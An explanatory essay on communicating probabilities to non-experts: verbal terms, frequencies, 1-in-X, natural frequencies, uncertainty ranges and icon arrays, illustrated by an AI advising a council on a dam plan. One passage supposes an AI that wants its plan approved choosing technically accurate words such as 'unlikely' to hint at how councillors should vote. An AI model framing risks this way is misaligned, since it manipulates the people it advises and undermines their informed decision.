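Some organisations have tried to solve the problem by assigning numerical ranges to the words, but their ranges differ. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the standard for US intelligence reports, defines "very unlikely" as 5–20% and "likely" as 55–80%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "very unlikely" for anything below 10% and "likely" for anything above 66%. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" under ICD 203 but "unlikely" on the IPCC scale. NATO has a third scale, and UK emergency planners sort risks into likelihood bands.

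Definitions help only readers who look at them. David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports with a link to the table of definitions, and people clicked on it only about one time in eight. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether a different layout would help. They gave 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports, including one saying the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. One group saw only the words, a second could click through to the ICD 203 table, a third could see the official range by moving the mouse over the word, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". For each statement, people gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors had in mind.

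The researchers then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone answers 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% for the table, 40% for the mouse-over and 66% for the brackets. About half the people who had the table or the mouse-over never used it. People's single best estimates fell inside the official range 82% of the time with brackets and 59% with words alone.

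Brackets also worked best in Budescu's climate studies, but scores were much lower. In one study, 30% of best estimates fell inside the IPCC's range when it appeared in brackets, against 21% with no guidance and 19% with the table, so the table did not help. A repeat in 24 countries and 17 languages again favoured brackets. Wintle and colleagues attributed the lower scores partly to the IPCC's overlapping definitions. "Likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", which few readers would expect. Budescu's team also suspected that people's political views influenced how they read climate statements. Writing both ends of a range, such as "0–33%" instead of "less than 33%", seems to help.

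A forecast that gives a numeric range may not need a probability word as well. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this on 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Everyone first saw NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%, although some saw it without the numbers. They then read an invented forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Among those who had seen the full scale, 69% gave a best estimate inside the intended range when the forecast included that range, with or without the word, compared with 40% when it included only the word. The typical estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", partly because more than a third of the people who saw only words answered "about 50%".

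The word did no harm in that experiment, but adding words did distort estimates when 339 people read about the side effects of a cancer drug. Yang and colleagues report that adding words to the numerical bands raised the estimates for every side effect, four of them significantly. The results probably differ because NATO's "unlikely" is close to what people ordinarily mean by it, whereas the leaflets use "common" for chances that most people would not call common. A number in brackets can correct a word that is slightly off, but it cannot fully overcome one that suggests a very different chance. The problem is extreme for a dam breach, because even "rare" makes many people think of a chance thousands of times too large.

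### How the event and the phrasing change the meaning

The same word can suggest a different number when the outcome is more serious. In the review by Andreadis and colleagues, "rare" averaged 10% for severe side effects and 14% for mild ones, while "common" averaged 43% for severe and 50% for mild. People may already expect severe harms to happen less often and lower their estimates to match. The differences are small, and each average comes from only three studies. Polite speakers also tend to choose words that convey a lower risk, so a listener who suspects that an adviser is softening bad news may raise the estimate instead. It is hard to predict which adjustment a councillor would make for a dam.

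Words also direct attention towards an event or away from it. "There is some possibility that the treatment will work" makes readers think of reasons why it might, while "It is quite uncertain that the treatment will work" makes them think of reasons why it might not. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment after the first kind of phrase as after the second, although a separate group had given both phrases the same numerical probability. Defining the words would not remove this effect, since people already took both phrases to mean the same probability.

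An AI that wanted its plan approved could say that a dam breach is "unlikely", while an opponent could say that there is "a small chance" of one. Both would be describing the probability accurately while hinting at how to vote. Numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it, because an adviser still has to choose between giving the chance that the dam fails and the chance that it holds.

People also use "unlikely" for outcomes that are extreme, whatever their probability. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen and colleagues showed people how long a batch of laptop batteries had lasted and asked them to complete a sentence about how long it was "improbable" that a battery would last. Many chose a time longer than any battery in the batch had lasted. People put "unlikely" at 18% when researchers ask for a number, but they may have in mind an outcome that never happens. If the dam fails, there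 is a 1 in 10 chance of the worst breach, in which 1,200 people die. ICD 203 would call that "very unlikely", and a councillor could easily think the adviser had included the worst outcome imaginable just to be thorough.

People disagree most about the words an adviser needs to describe rare disasters. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" varied much more between people (standard deviations of about 21 points) than estimates for "likely" and "very likely" (about 13 points).

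### How language models use the words

Readers of an AI's estimate need to know whether it uses words like "unlikely" as people do. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 terms, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the terms in the same order as people and matched their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Most of the models' other numbers were higher than people's. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. If a model used "possible" to describe a roughly even chance, a typical reader would underestimate that chance.

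The researchers suggest, on weak evidence, that the gap may be wider for negative terms such as "unlikely", which would matter most for warnings about harm. The gap for these terms was 2.1 percentage points wider on average, a difference that was borderline statistically significant and no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers. The upward shift itself appeared with and without explanations.

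A model might interpret a word in one way and use it in another. To check, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a fitting word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. A model that answered 50 every time would have been off by 25 on average, and four small models did worse than that. Newer models have since replaced the best ones in this test and may do better. But an average error of 4.5 points is 1,500 times the yearly chance that the dam breaches, and the test used only whole percentages.

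Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found a bias that would mislead readers in the opposite direction. Nine models read a set of forecasts, for example of a catastrophic flood, and chose one of seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Measured against experts' official definitions of these terms, all nine tended to overstate the chance. This is compatible with the earlier result, because that study compared models with ordinary readers, who do not follow the official definitions either. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average and leaned in neither direction by much, whereas most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points.

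Even GPT-5.4 did badly at describing how firm a forecast was. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for describing likelihood but 0.37 for describing uncertainty, or 0.57 on a more generous measure. All the models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however firm the forecast. Giving them the summary statistics did not help, so they seem to struggle with choosing the words rather than with the arithmetic. A council that wants to know how well the engineers understand the dam should therefore ask the AI for a range, because its wording is a poor guide. The study did not test how models describe very rare events, since its lowest probability was 5%.

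A study published in *npj Complexity* in 2026 compared how people and older models, including GPT-4, interpret 17 probability phrases. They differed on 13, according to *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article by Ballon from the research institute where the study began. People took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it near four-fifths. They agreed closely on phrases such as "almost certain" and "almost no chance". An earlier version of the work, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), found that GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people than the more capable GPT-4, so a better model does not automatically use these words more as people do.

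A model may also use probability words differently from people when describing its confidence in its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, worked out which number for each phrase best predicted whether GPT-4o had answered a science question correctly. For "very likely" it was 36%, whereas people take the phrase to mean about 85%. This result comes from one older model and one set of questions. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found, in favour of words, that models' hedging words matched their accuracy better than their stated percentages did. Developers can also train a model to use the words as people do. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this with a table of what people take 35 common expressions to mean. These papers concern whether a model's answer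 is correct, which is easier to check than the chance that a dam will fail.

AI developers' published rules cover honesty about uncertainty in general terms. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, lists being "calibrated" as part of honesty, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his commentary *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Being calibrated means conveying no more and no less confidence than the evidence supports. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version contained the rule "Express uncertainty". This was a guideline, which ranked below the rule against lying.

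A model could follow either rule and still mislead a council. If it estimates a risk at 30% and writes "unlikely", it has expressed its uncertainty, but a reader who takes the word to mean 10% will misread the estimate. Mayank Kejriwal, who led the *npj Complexity* study, suggests that AI systems should show how they interpret such a word or give a numerical range with it.

### The case for words

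People who defend verbal terms often say that a number looks more exact than the evidence behind it. For example, "3 in 100,000" sounds like a count of breaches when it is a judgement about one dam. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit objected to numbers for this reason when their colleague Barnes promoted a format such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Barnes reported that the analysts got used to it over eight years, and that the numbers made people pay more attention to their judgements. Barnes favoured the change, but the account does show that such a unit can work with numbers.

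A vague word also hides how much the adviser knows. "Unlikely" could mean a well-measured 20% or a guess somewhere between 2% and 40%. A range avoids false precision and still says something definite. If the engineers thought the dam's yearly risk could be anywhere from 1 to 10 in 100,000, the adviser could give that range. Mandel and Irwin's results support this approach, because their experiment used numerical ranges and people understood them much better than the words. However, those ranges were 30 percentage points wide, and people may find a range of very small chances harder to interpret.

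Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues studied, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words. In the other two, parents answering questions about newborn care and women who had had breast cancer, slightly more than half preferred words. Some people find numbers difficult, and a doctor may reasonably begin with words for such a patient, but a patient who prefers words may still not understand them as the doctor intends.

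### Chances too small for the scales

The official scales were designed for forecasts and side effects, and they have few words for very small chances. The lowest term covers everything below 1% on the IPCC scale ("exceptionally unlikely"), chances of up to 5% on the ICD 203 scale ("almost no chance"), and everything below 10% on the NATO scale.

With the plan, the dam has a 3 in 100,000 chance of breaching each year. A dam 300 times as likely to breach would have a 9 in 1,000 chance each year, or about a one in six chance within 20 years. No council would accept that for a valley of 2,000 people, yet on the IPCC's scale a breach in any one year would be "exceptionally unlikely" for both dams.

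The scales are no better at showing what the plan changes:

| | Without the plan → with it | IPCC | ICD 203 | Drug labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road floods, one winter | 4 → 6 in 100 | very unlikely → very unlikely | almost no chance → very unlikely | common → common |
| Road floods at least once in 20 winters | 56 → 71 in 100 | more likely than not → likely | likely → likely | very common → very common |
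| Dam breaches at least once in 20 years | 2 → 6 in 10,000 | exceptionally unlikely → exceptionally unlikely | almost no chance → almost no chance | rare → rare |

The plan triples the risk of a breach, but none of the scales shows this increase. On the ICD 203 scale, only road flooding in a single winter seems to get worse, and that is because 5% is a boundary between two terms. An AI that reported the plan's effects in these terms would follow the standard correctly but leave out the most important consequence.

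More words for very small chances would separate the two dams, but readers do not reliably tell such words apart. On the drug-label scale, where "very rare" means a chance below 0.01%, a breach in any one year would be "very rare" for the first dam and "uncommon" for the second. But among the women at the breast cancer check-ups, 51% chose 1 in 10,000 for "very rare", fewer than chose it for "rare". Wintle and colleagues also warn that people may struggle to remember or tell apart more than seven terms.

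For a rare catastrophe, the adviser should give the number and treat any word as optional. If a councillor asks for a word, the adviser could say "very unlikely, about 6 in 10,000 over the 20 years". The adviser should immediately add that the chance without the plan is 2 in 10,000, because "very unlikely" describes both chances equally well.

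## Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

An adviser who uses a number must also choose how to write it. With the reservoir plan, the chance that the riverside road floods in any one winter is 6%, or 6 in 100, or about 1 in 17. Writers on risk often recommend frequencies such as 6 in 100, saying that people understand them better than percentages. This advice confuses two claims, only one of which has much evidence behind it.

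A *simple frequency* gives a single chance as a count out of a fixed round number, such as 6 in 100. *Natural frequencies* are linked counts from one population. For example, out of 10,000 days, 10 might be dangerous, and an alarm might sound on 9 of those 10 and on 500 of the safe days. People use such counts to work out a *conditional probability*, the chance of one thing given another, such as the chance of danger once an alarm has sounded. Experiments show that natural frequencies make this calculation easier, but these experiments don't establish that "6 in 100" is clearer than "6%".

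### Writing a single chance

The Making Numbers Meaningful review sorted its evidence by the formats each experiment compared, what readers had to do with the numbers, and what the researchers measured, so one experiment could supply several findings. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker give the example of a study that tests how percentages, bar charts and icon arrays (grids of coloured symbols) affect memory, comparison and choice, which would supply nine findings. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) reports a total of 1,119 findings from the papers on probabilities.

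*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reviewers graded this evidence. Experts scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, based on factors such as the sample size, the statistics and whether the comparison was fair. They set aside findings that scored 4 or less and checked whether the rest agreed. Evidence is "strong" if nearly all the findings on a question agree and at least one scored 7 or more. "Moderate" and "weak" evidence meet lower standards. If significant results point in opposite directions, the evidence is "insufficient", however many studies there are. The grades indicate how sure the reviewers are that an effect exists, not how large it is, so there can be strong evidence for a small effect.

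Five findings compared percentages with rates out of a fixed number such as 100, and none showed a significant difference in how likely the event seemed. The reviewers call this strong evidence. Any difference between the formats' effects is probably small, though the findings do not prove there is none. The evidence is insufficient to say which format people read or remember more accurately. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) cites one experiment in which people recalled rates slightly better, another that favoured percentages, and a third in which people read percentages off a drug table more easily than rates.

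For the road, then, an adviser can write either 6% or 6 in 100, but the dam's percentages fall below 1%. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues (2021), in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, report some evidence that people find 0.1% harder to understand than 1 in 1,000, perhaps because they have trouble moving a decimal point. That favours "6 in 10,000" over "0.06%" for the chance of a breach in 20 years. In one large study, people also remembered whole-number percentages best and trusted a percentage less when it had more than one decimal place.

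The *1-in-X format* always has a numerator of 1, so 4 in 100 becomes 1 in 25 and 6 in 100 becomes about 1 in 17. This format makes a chance seem larger. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this effect as strong. Of the 22 findings they weighed, 16 showed it and 6 showed no effect. They also found moderate evidence that the format makes people more inclined to act on a risk.

The "1 in X" format modestly raises people's estimates of a probability. *Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using "1-in-X" ratios* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2017) reports an increase of 0.42 standard deviations, or about one higher estimate for every seven people who see the format. People who are good with numbers are just as prone to the effect, and it also occurs with good outcomes such as winning a lottery. A combined analysis of four experiments found that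 people overestimated chances in this format, and by more than they did with rates such as 10 in 100, so it does not appear to correct a tendency to underestimate risks. Researchers do not yet know why the effect happens.

Doctors still favor the 1-in-X format. Sirota and colleagues asked 131 British family doctors how they would tell a pregnant patient her risk of having a baby with Down syndrome, and the doctors chose 1-in-X for 80.4% of their answers. It was also the most common format for medical probabilities on the National Health Service website, where it made up 45.7% of the numerical expressions. An AI that copied the habits of medical writers would use it often.

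Using 1-in-X to keep councillors from ignoring the dam would make the risk seem larger both with and without the plan, and would further alarm councillors who already think only of the breach. The format also makes the two risks harder to compare, because the smaller risk has the larger number. Over 20 years, the risk is 1 in 5,000 without the plan and about 1 in 1,667 with it. In two experiments, people were better at picking the larger of two chances when they saw rates with the same denominator, although two other experiments found no such advantage. Bonner and colleagues advise against the format in material for patients, and Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found strong evidence for that advice.

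*Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (Kube, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) asked 244 people online to estimate their own risk of a side effect from each of four imaginary medicines. For three of the medicines, people who read a frequency expected a higher risk than people who read a percentage. This may largely be another case of the 1-in-X effect, rather than an effect of frequencies in general, because every frequency that gave the chance of *having* the side effect was in the 1-in-X format, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. But the 1-in-X effect may not explain the whole gap, because some participants instead read the chance of *avoiding* the side effect, such as 9 in 10 or 90%, and the gap between formats was not significantly smaller for them.

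The same researchers then ran two laboratory experiments with a drug-free cream that they described as a painkiller. In one, they told 179 people either the chance that the cream would cause itching, written as "1 out of 4" or 25%, or the matching chance that it would not. The format did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to itch. The other experiment used 6 out of 10 and 60%. People who read the percentage gave a higher average estimate, 51% against 42%, but that difference was not significant either. Altogether, an adviser has little reason to think that "6 in 100" will frighten a council more than "6%".

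### Keeping the denominator the same

Chances that appear side by side should have the same denominator. Ancker and colleagues found that people calculate more accurately with rates when the denominators match. The difference between 6 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 is easy to work out, but few people could do it in their heads if the same chances were written as 1 in 1,667 and 1 in 5,000.

Many authors give another reason for matching denominators, *denominator neglect*, which is the tendency to focus on the top number and pay too little attention to the bottom one. A councillor who did this would worry more about 60 in 100,000 than about 6 in 10,000, although the chance is the same. The evidence for it is mixed. Ancker and colleagues describe two experiments by Yamagishi in which people's feelings about a risk depended more on the top number than on the bottom one. But in four of five other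 findings, changing the size of the numbers made no difference to how likely the event seemed. Someone who looked only at the top number would also find 1 in 10 less worrying than 10 in 100, which is the opposite of the 1-in-X effect. The main reason to match denominators is therefore that it makes the arithmetic easier.

Matching them can be awkward when one risk is much larger than another. Bonner and colleagues report that people understand and remember small denominators such as 100 better than large ones such as 10,000. They suggest that if one risk is above 1% and another is 0.1%, both should be out of 1,000, so that the reader sees only whole numbers. The dam needs at least 10,000:

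| Chance of at least one in 20 years | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Road floods | about 5,600 in 10,000 | about 7,100 in 10,000 |
| Dam breaches | 2 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |

"71 in 100" would be better than the clumsy "7,100 in 10,000" in a paragraph about the road alone. But when the road's risk appears alongside the dam's, giving both out of 10,000 is safer. Otherwise a hurried reader could see "6 in 100" for one winter's flooding and "6 in 10,000" for a breach, and remember only that both were 6.

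### What an alarm means

Suppose a sensor monitors the reservoir, and the AI proposes evacuating the valley whenever the sensor's alarm sounds. On 1 day in 1,000, the water puts dangerous pressure on the dam, though the dam will usually hold. The alarm sounds on 9 out of 10 dangerous days and on 5% of safe days. The council wants to know how likely it is that the pressure is dangerous when the alarm sounds.

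Many people would answer 9 in 10. That is the chance of an alarm given danger, whereas the council is asking about the chance of danger given an alarm. With probabilities, the calculation is:

chance of danger given an alarm = (0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) = about 0.018

With natural frequencies, one imagines 10,000 days and counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
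| Dangerous days | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe days | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All days | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

About 9 of the 509 alarms are real, which is less than 2%. The sensor still has some use, because on a day without an alarm the chance of danger falls from 10 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But the council would evacuate the valley about 19 times a year, and the danger would be real only about once every three years.

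Both methods give the same answer, but the counts require less work. The 9 in 10 and the 5% describe different groups of days, one far larger than the other, so a reader who has only those rates must multiply each rate by the size of its group. The counts 9 and 500 already reflect the difference in size, so the reader only has to add them.

The medical evidence review *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Cochrane, 2011) is the main support for natural frequencies. It covers 35 studies, some on other questions such as relative risk. Health professionals and the public understood natural frequencies better than percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw natural frequencies did better than about three-quarters of those who saw percentages. All of this evidence came from diagnostic and screening tests,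 where people have to work out what a positive result means.

The review's summary makes the two claims easy to confuse. It illustrates the formats by comparing a "10%" risk of a hip fracture with "100 of 1000" people, which is a single probability that requires no calculation. A reader could easily conclude that the benefit applies to any risk rewritten as a frequency. Ancker and colleagues use the term "natural frequencies" only for linked counts, partly to avoid this confusion. Their project's article on calculations with such counts was still in preparation when the other articles appeared.

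The evidence also has gaps that matter for a council. Cochrane rated it as moderate quality, and the review's searches ended in 2007. None of the studies included policy makers or measured what people did afterwards. Even with natural frequencies, 76% of people got the answer wrong in an analysis of many experiments cited by Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*. An AI should therefore do the calculation itself and give the result, "about 9 of every 509 alarms are real", with the table beside it so that councillors can see where it comes from.

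Natural frequencies become awkward when there is more than one test. Schulz and colleagues gave 329 medical and psychology students a problem about a virus test, once with natural frequencies and once with *odds*, which compare the number of cases with the number of non-cases. In the odds version, the students read that the chance of infection was "10 to 990" and that a positive test increased it eightfold. The odds were therefore 80 to 990 after one positive test and 640 to 990 after two.

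On the problem with one positive test, 36.2% of the students answered correctly with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds. On the problem with two, 4.9% answered correctly with natural frequencies and 10.6% with odds. Students using natural frequencies had to turn the counts back into rates and multiply again for the second test, and many repeated their answer for one test. Those using odds only had to multiply by eight a second time. The advantage of natural frequencies for a single test was not significant among the psychology students, who are probably more like lay readers than the medical students are.

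The same method works for the sensor. The odds of danger on any day are 1 to 999. An alarm is 18 times as likely on a dangerous day as on a safe one (90% divided by 5%), so after an alarm the odds are 18 to 999, or about 1 real alarm for every 56 false ones. If a second sensor of the same quality also sounds, the odds become 324 to 999, or a chance of about 1 in 4. This assumes the sensors err independently. If a strong wind sets off both, the council learns very little from the second alarm.

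Odds make the calculation simpler, but they are a poor way to tell a council the answer. Nearly 90% of the students got the two-test problem wrong even with odds. They also found odds harder to understand, and rated the same test as more accurate when it was described using odds. An AI can calculate with odds and then report counts: "In 10,000 days, both sensors would sound on about 33, and about 8 of those would be dangerous."

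### Putting a range around a probability

The sensor's error rates could come from a trial period, but the chance of a breach is a judgement. Suppose again that the engineers' best estimate of the yearly risk with the plan is 3 in 100,000, with a range from 1 to 10. Over 20 years, that is about 6 in 10,000, with a range from 2 to 20.

An adviser who gives a range should also give a best estimate, use the same denominator throughout and say how sure the engineers are that the true figure lies inside the range. The adviser should also explain the reason for the uncertainty, such as an old survey of the foundations, because the council might prefer to pay for a new survey before it votes. If the range is lopsided, the best estimate may be lower than the average. For instance, if the engineers thought that 1, 3 and 10 in 100,000 were equally likely, the average would be 4.7 in 100,000, and the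 adviser should use that average to calculate the expected loss.

Separate ranges for the two options can hide the effect of the plan. If the engineers are sure that the plan triples the danger but unsure of the starting level, the 20-year range is about 0.7 to 7 in 10,000 without the plan and 2 to 20 with it. These ranges overlap, so a councillor might conclude that the plan may make no difference. In fact it triples the risk wherever the true figure lies. Giving the figures in pairs avoids the problem:

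| Breach within 20 years, out of 10,000 | Without the plan | With the plan | Added by the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the dam is safer than expected | 0.7 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Best estimate | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| If the dam is weaker than expected | 7 | 20 | 13 |

Pairs also prevent an unfair comparison. Bonner and colleagues report that people tend to avoid options with uncertain probabilities, so they advise caution with ranges. If the AI gave a range only for the plan, refusing would seem better understood, even though the engineers know no more about the dam's present risk than about its future risk.

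Experiments have had mixed results on whether a range makes a risk seem larger. In 5 of the 12 findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people thought the event was more likely or worried about it more when they were shown the uncertainty. The other findings showed no difference. In a separate comparison, a wide range raised the perceived chance but a narrow one did not. People may also find it a little easier to answer questions about a single figure than about a range, but the evidence is weak.

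*What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (2024) notes that studies of ranges such as "20%–30%" have frequently found no effect on trust, although advisers often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce it. When people do react, they may think the source more honest but less competent. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (2025), adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary of a health trial made it seem less trustworthy to Norwegians, but the drop among Americans was smaller and not significant. People who saw the uncertainty were also less willing to follow the health measure, which may be a sensible response to weaker evidence.

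How an adviser expresses uncertainty seems to matter more than whether they mention it. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reports that a vague sentence such as "There is some uncertainty around this estimate" can reduce trust more than a numerical range does, though the effect is small. People also respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. In one study of an acne drug's side effects, giving a range made the source seem less credible, except when the range was fairly narrow and the source was a local doctor instead of a drug company. An AI recommending its own plan may look more like the drug company than the local doctor. It should not narrow the range to seem more credible, because a range that is too narrow misstates what the engineers know.

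Admitting uncertainty can also protect trust when an estimate changes. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. Their trust in the representative fell, but it fell less if the original message had admitted some uncertainty. An AI that advises the same council for years will have to revise some of its estimates. If it first says "6 in 10,000" and a new survey raises the figure to 15, the council may think the AI was wrong. Saying "about 6 in 10,000, but possibly as high as 20" would let the council know from the start that the figure could rise.

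## Icon arrays and other pictures of probability

An *icon array* is a grid of symbols, usually ten rows of ten, in which the coloured symbols stand for the cases where an event happens. It turns a simple frequency such as 6 in 100 into a picture. In the pair below, each symbol is one winter on the riverside road:

```
Refuse the plan          Approve the plan

· · · · · · · · · ·      · · · · · · · · · ·
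· · · · · · · · · ·      · · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·      · · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·      · · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·      · · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·      · · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·      · · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·      · · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·      · · · · · · · · · ·
■ ■ ■ ■ · · · · · ·      ■ ■ ■ ■ ▲ ▲ · · · ·
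```

Squares are winters when the road would flood anyway, triangles are the extra floods that the plan adds, and dots are winters without a flood. A reader can count the floods or compare them with the whole grid. Counting is easy because people recognise groups of up to about four objects at a glance. The dots show what the 4 and the 6 are out of.

### Leaving out the unaffected cases

According to *Probability Size Matters* (Okan, Stone and Parillo, 2020), graphs that show only the people or cases a harm affects tend to make a risk seem larger, and people keener to avoid it, than graphs that also show everyone at risk. Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003), in *Foreground:background salience*, tested one possible reason, that the graphs draw attention to the number of people harmed. Most of the early studies used risks below 10%. Okan, Stone and Parillo tried larger ones and found that the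 effect shrinks as the probability grows. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence that these graphs change how people see a risk as moderate to strong, but they did not find evidence of that strength for changes in what people intend or do.

For the dam, a graph of this kind would show two symbols next to six. Like the phrase "three times as likely", it would convey the relative risk but not how large either risk is.

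A full array may have the opposite effect. In *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects*, people read about a very rare side effect of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and rated how much more averse to the vaccine it made them, from 0 (no more) to 1 (much more). The average was 0.53 with an icon array and 0.66 without a picture. This experiment comes closest to the dam's tiny probability, but it measured people's alarm rather than their judgement.

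### Icon arrays and bar charts

Kandel, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons*, tested how well people see the difference between two probabilities. In an online study, they showed 341 people a series of charts for two seconds each. Some compared two charts side by side, with or without the difference coloured yellow. Others estimated the size of the yellow part, either in a single chart or in one of a pair.

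| Average error, in points out of 100 | Icon arrays | Bar charts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two charts, no highlighting | 5.05 | 5.39 |
| Comparing two charts, difference highlighted | 3.45 | 4.75 |
| Estimating the highlighted part of a single chart | 4.03 | 6.07 |
| Estimating the highlighted part, two charts shown | 2.87 | 4.79 |

People made more accurate estimates with icon arrays in every layout, and the best layout combined two charts with a highlighted difference. Without highlighting, people underestimated medium-sized differences by about 2 points. Icon arrays had their clearest advantage when the difference was below 20 or above 80, probably because people could count the few coloured symbols or the few empty ones. People who scored below average on a short test of numeracy and graph reading made larger errors, but the same formats helped them.

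The plan adds 2 floods in 100 winters, which is smaller than the average error in people's estimates with any of these layouts. A councillor can look for longer than two seconds and count the icons, but the numbers should still appear beside the picture.

Kandel and colleagues then had 164 people choose between two cancer drugs after seeing survival before and after treatment for three seconds. The drugs usually appeared in different formats, so the researchers could see whether a format attracted choices. Format made no difference among correct answers. But when people with higher test scores chose the worse drug, it was the one with the bar chart 61% of the time. When people with lower scores chose the worse drug, it was shown in plain side-by-side charts 42% of the time, compared with 33% if mistakes had been split evenly between the three layouts. This is odd because that layout had made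 differences look smaller in the first experiment. Reading a chart accurately and choosing well from it are evidently separate skills. An adviser can avoid the problem by showing every option in the same format.

Other studies are less favourable to icon arrays. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey of people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, who understood bar graphs better and preferred them. *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention* describes one study in which people remembered their risk less well just after seeing an icon array than after seeing numbers, though the difference disappeared within three weeks. In another study, people who saw a bar graph thought the risk was higher than those who saw an icon array, and were more likely to take preventive treatment. Icon arrays are a reasonable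 default for comparing two chances out of 100, but an adviser should not assume every reader finds them easier than numbers or bar graphs.

### Pictures that change choices without adding understanding

Walker, Stange and colleagues (2019), in *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments*, asked people how many of each of three lottery scratch cards they would buy. The cards' payback, the share of money staked that is returned as prizes, ranged from 67.89% to 68.39%. The card with the worst payback had the most unclaimed prizes. Buyers are tempted to rely on that number, but it indicates value only if they also know how many cards are left. When 193 people saw the payback as a percentage, they said they would buy an average of 3.1 of the worst card and 1.8 of the best.

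For another 200 people, the researchers replaced the percentages with one, three or five stars. The preference reversed, with people choosing an average of 2.7 of the best card and 1.7 of the worst. They understood payback no better than the first group, and slightly fewer called it useful.

The star ratings helped people choose better-value cards, but they also showed a gap of half a percentage point as five stars against one. On a $5 card, that gap is worth two and a half cents. The stars swayed people even though the researchers had told them the true range. An AI that rated dams with stars could let a trivial difference decide a vote, or hide a large difference by giving two dams the same rating.

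### Animation and interactivity

An AI usually presents its plan on a screen, so it could animate the picture, and there are plausible reasons to do so. *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics* describes arrays that fill up one symbol at a time, so that someone with a risk of 30 in 100 waits 30 times as long as someone with a risk of 1 in 100 and feels the difference. Other designs scatter and shuffle the coloured symbols to show that nobody can predict who will be affected.

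*Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* (Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues, 2012) tested ten versions of an icon array on 4,198 people. Participants chose between two imaginary cancer treatments that were equally effective, but one caused mouth and throat problems in 14 patients out of 100 and the other in 16. Among people more comfortable with numbers, 85% chose the safer treatment with a still array that grouped the coloured symbols together. This fell to 77% when the symbols were scattered, and to 68% when people had to press a button to shuffle them. Among people less comfortable with numbers, about three-quarters chose the safer treatment, and the version made no significant difference. Filling the array one symbol at a time worked as well as the still picture, but no animation worked significantly better.

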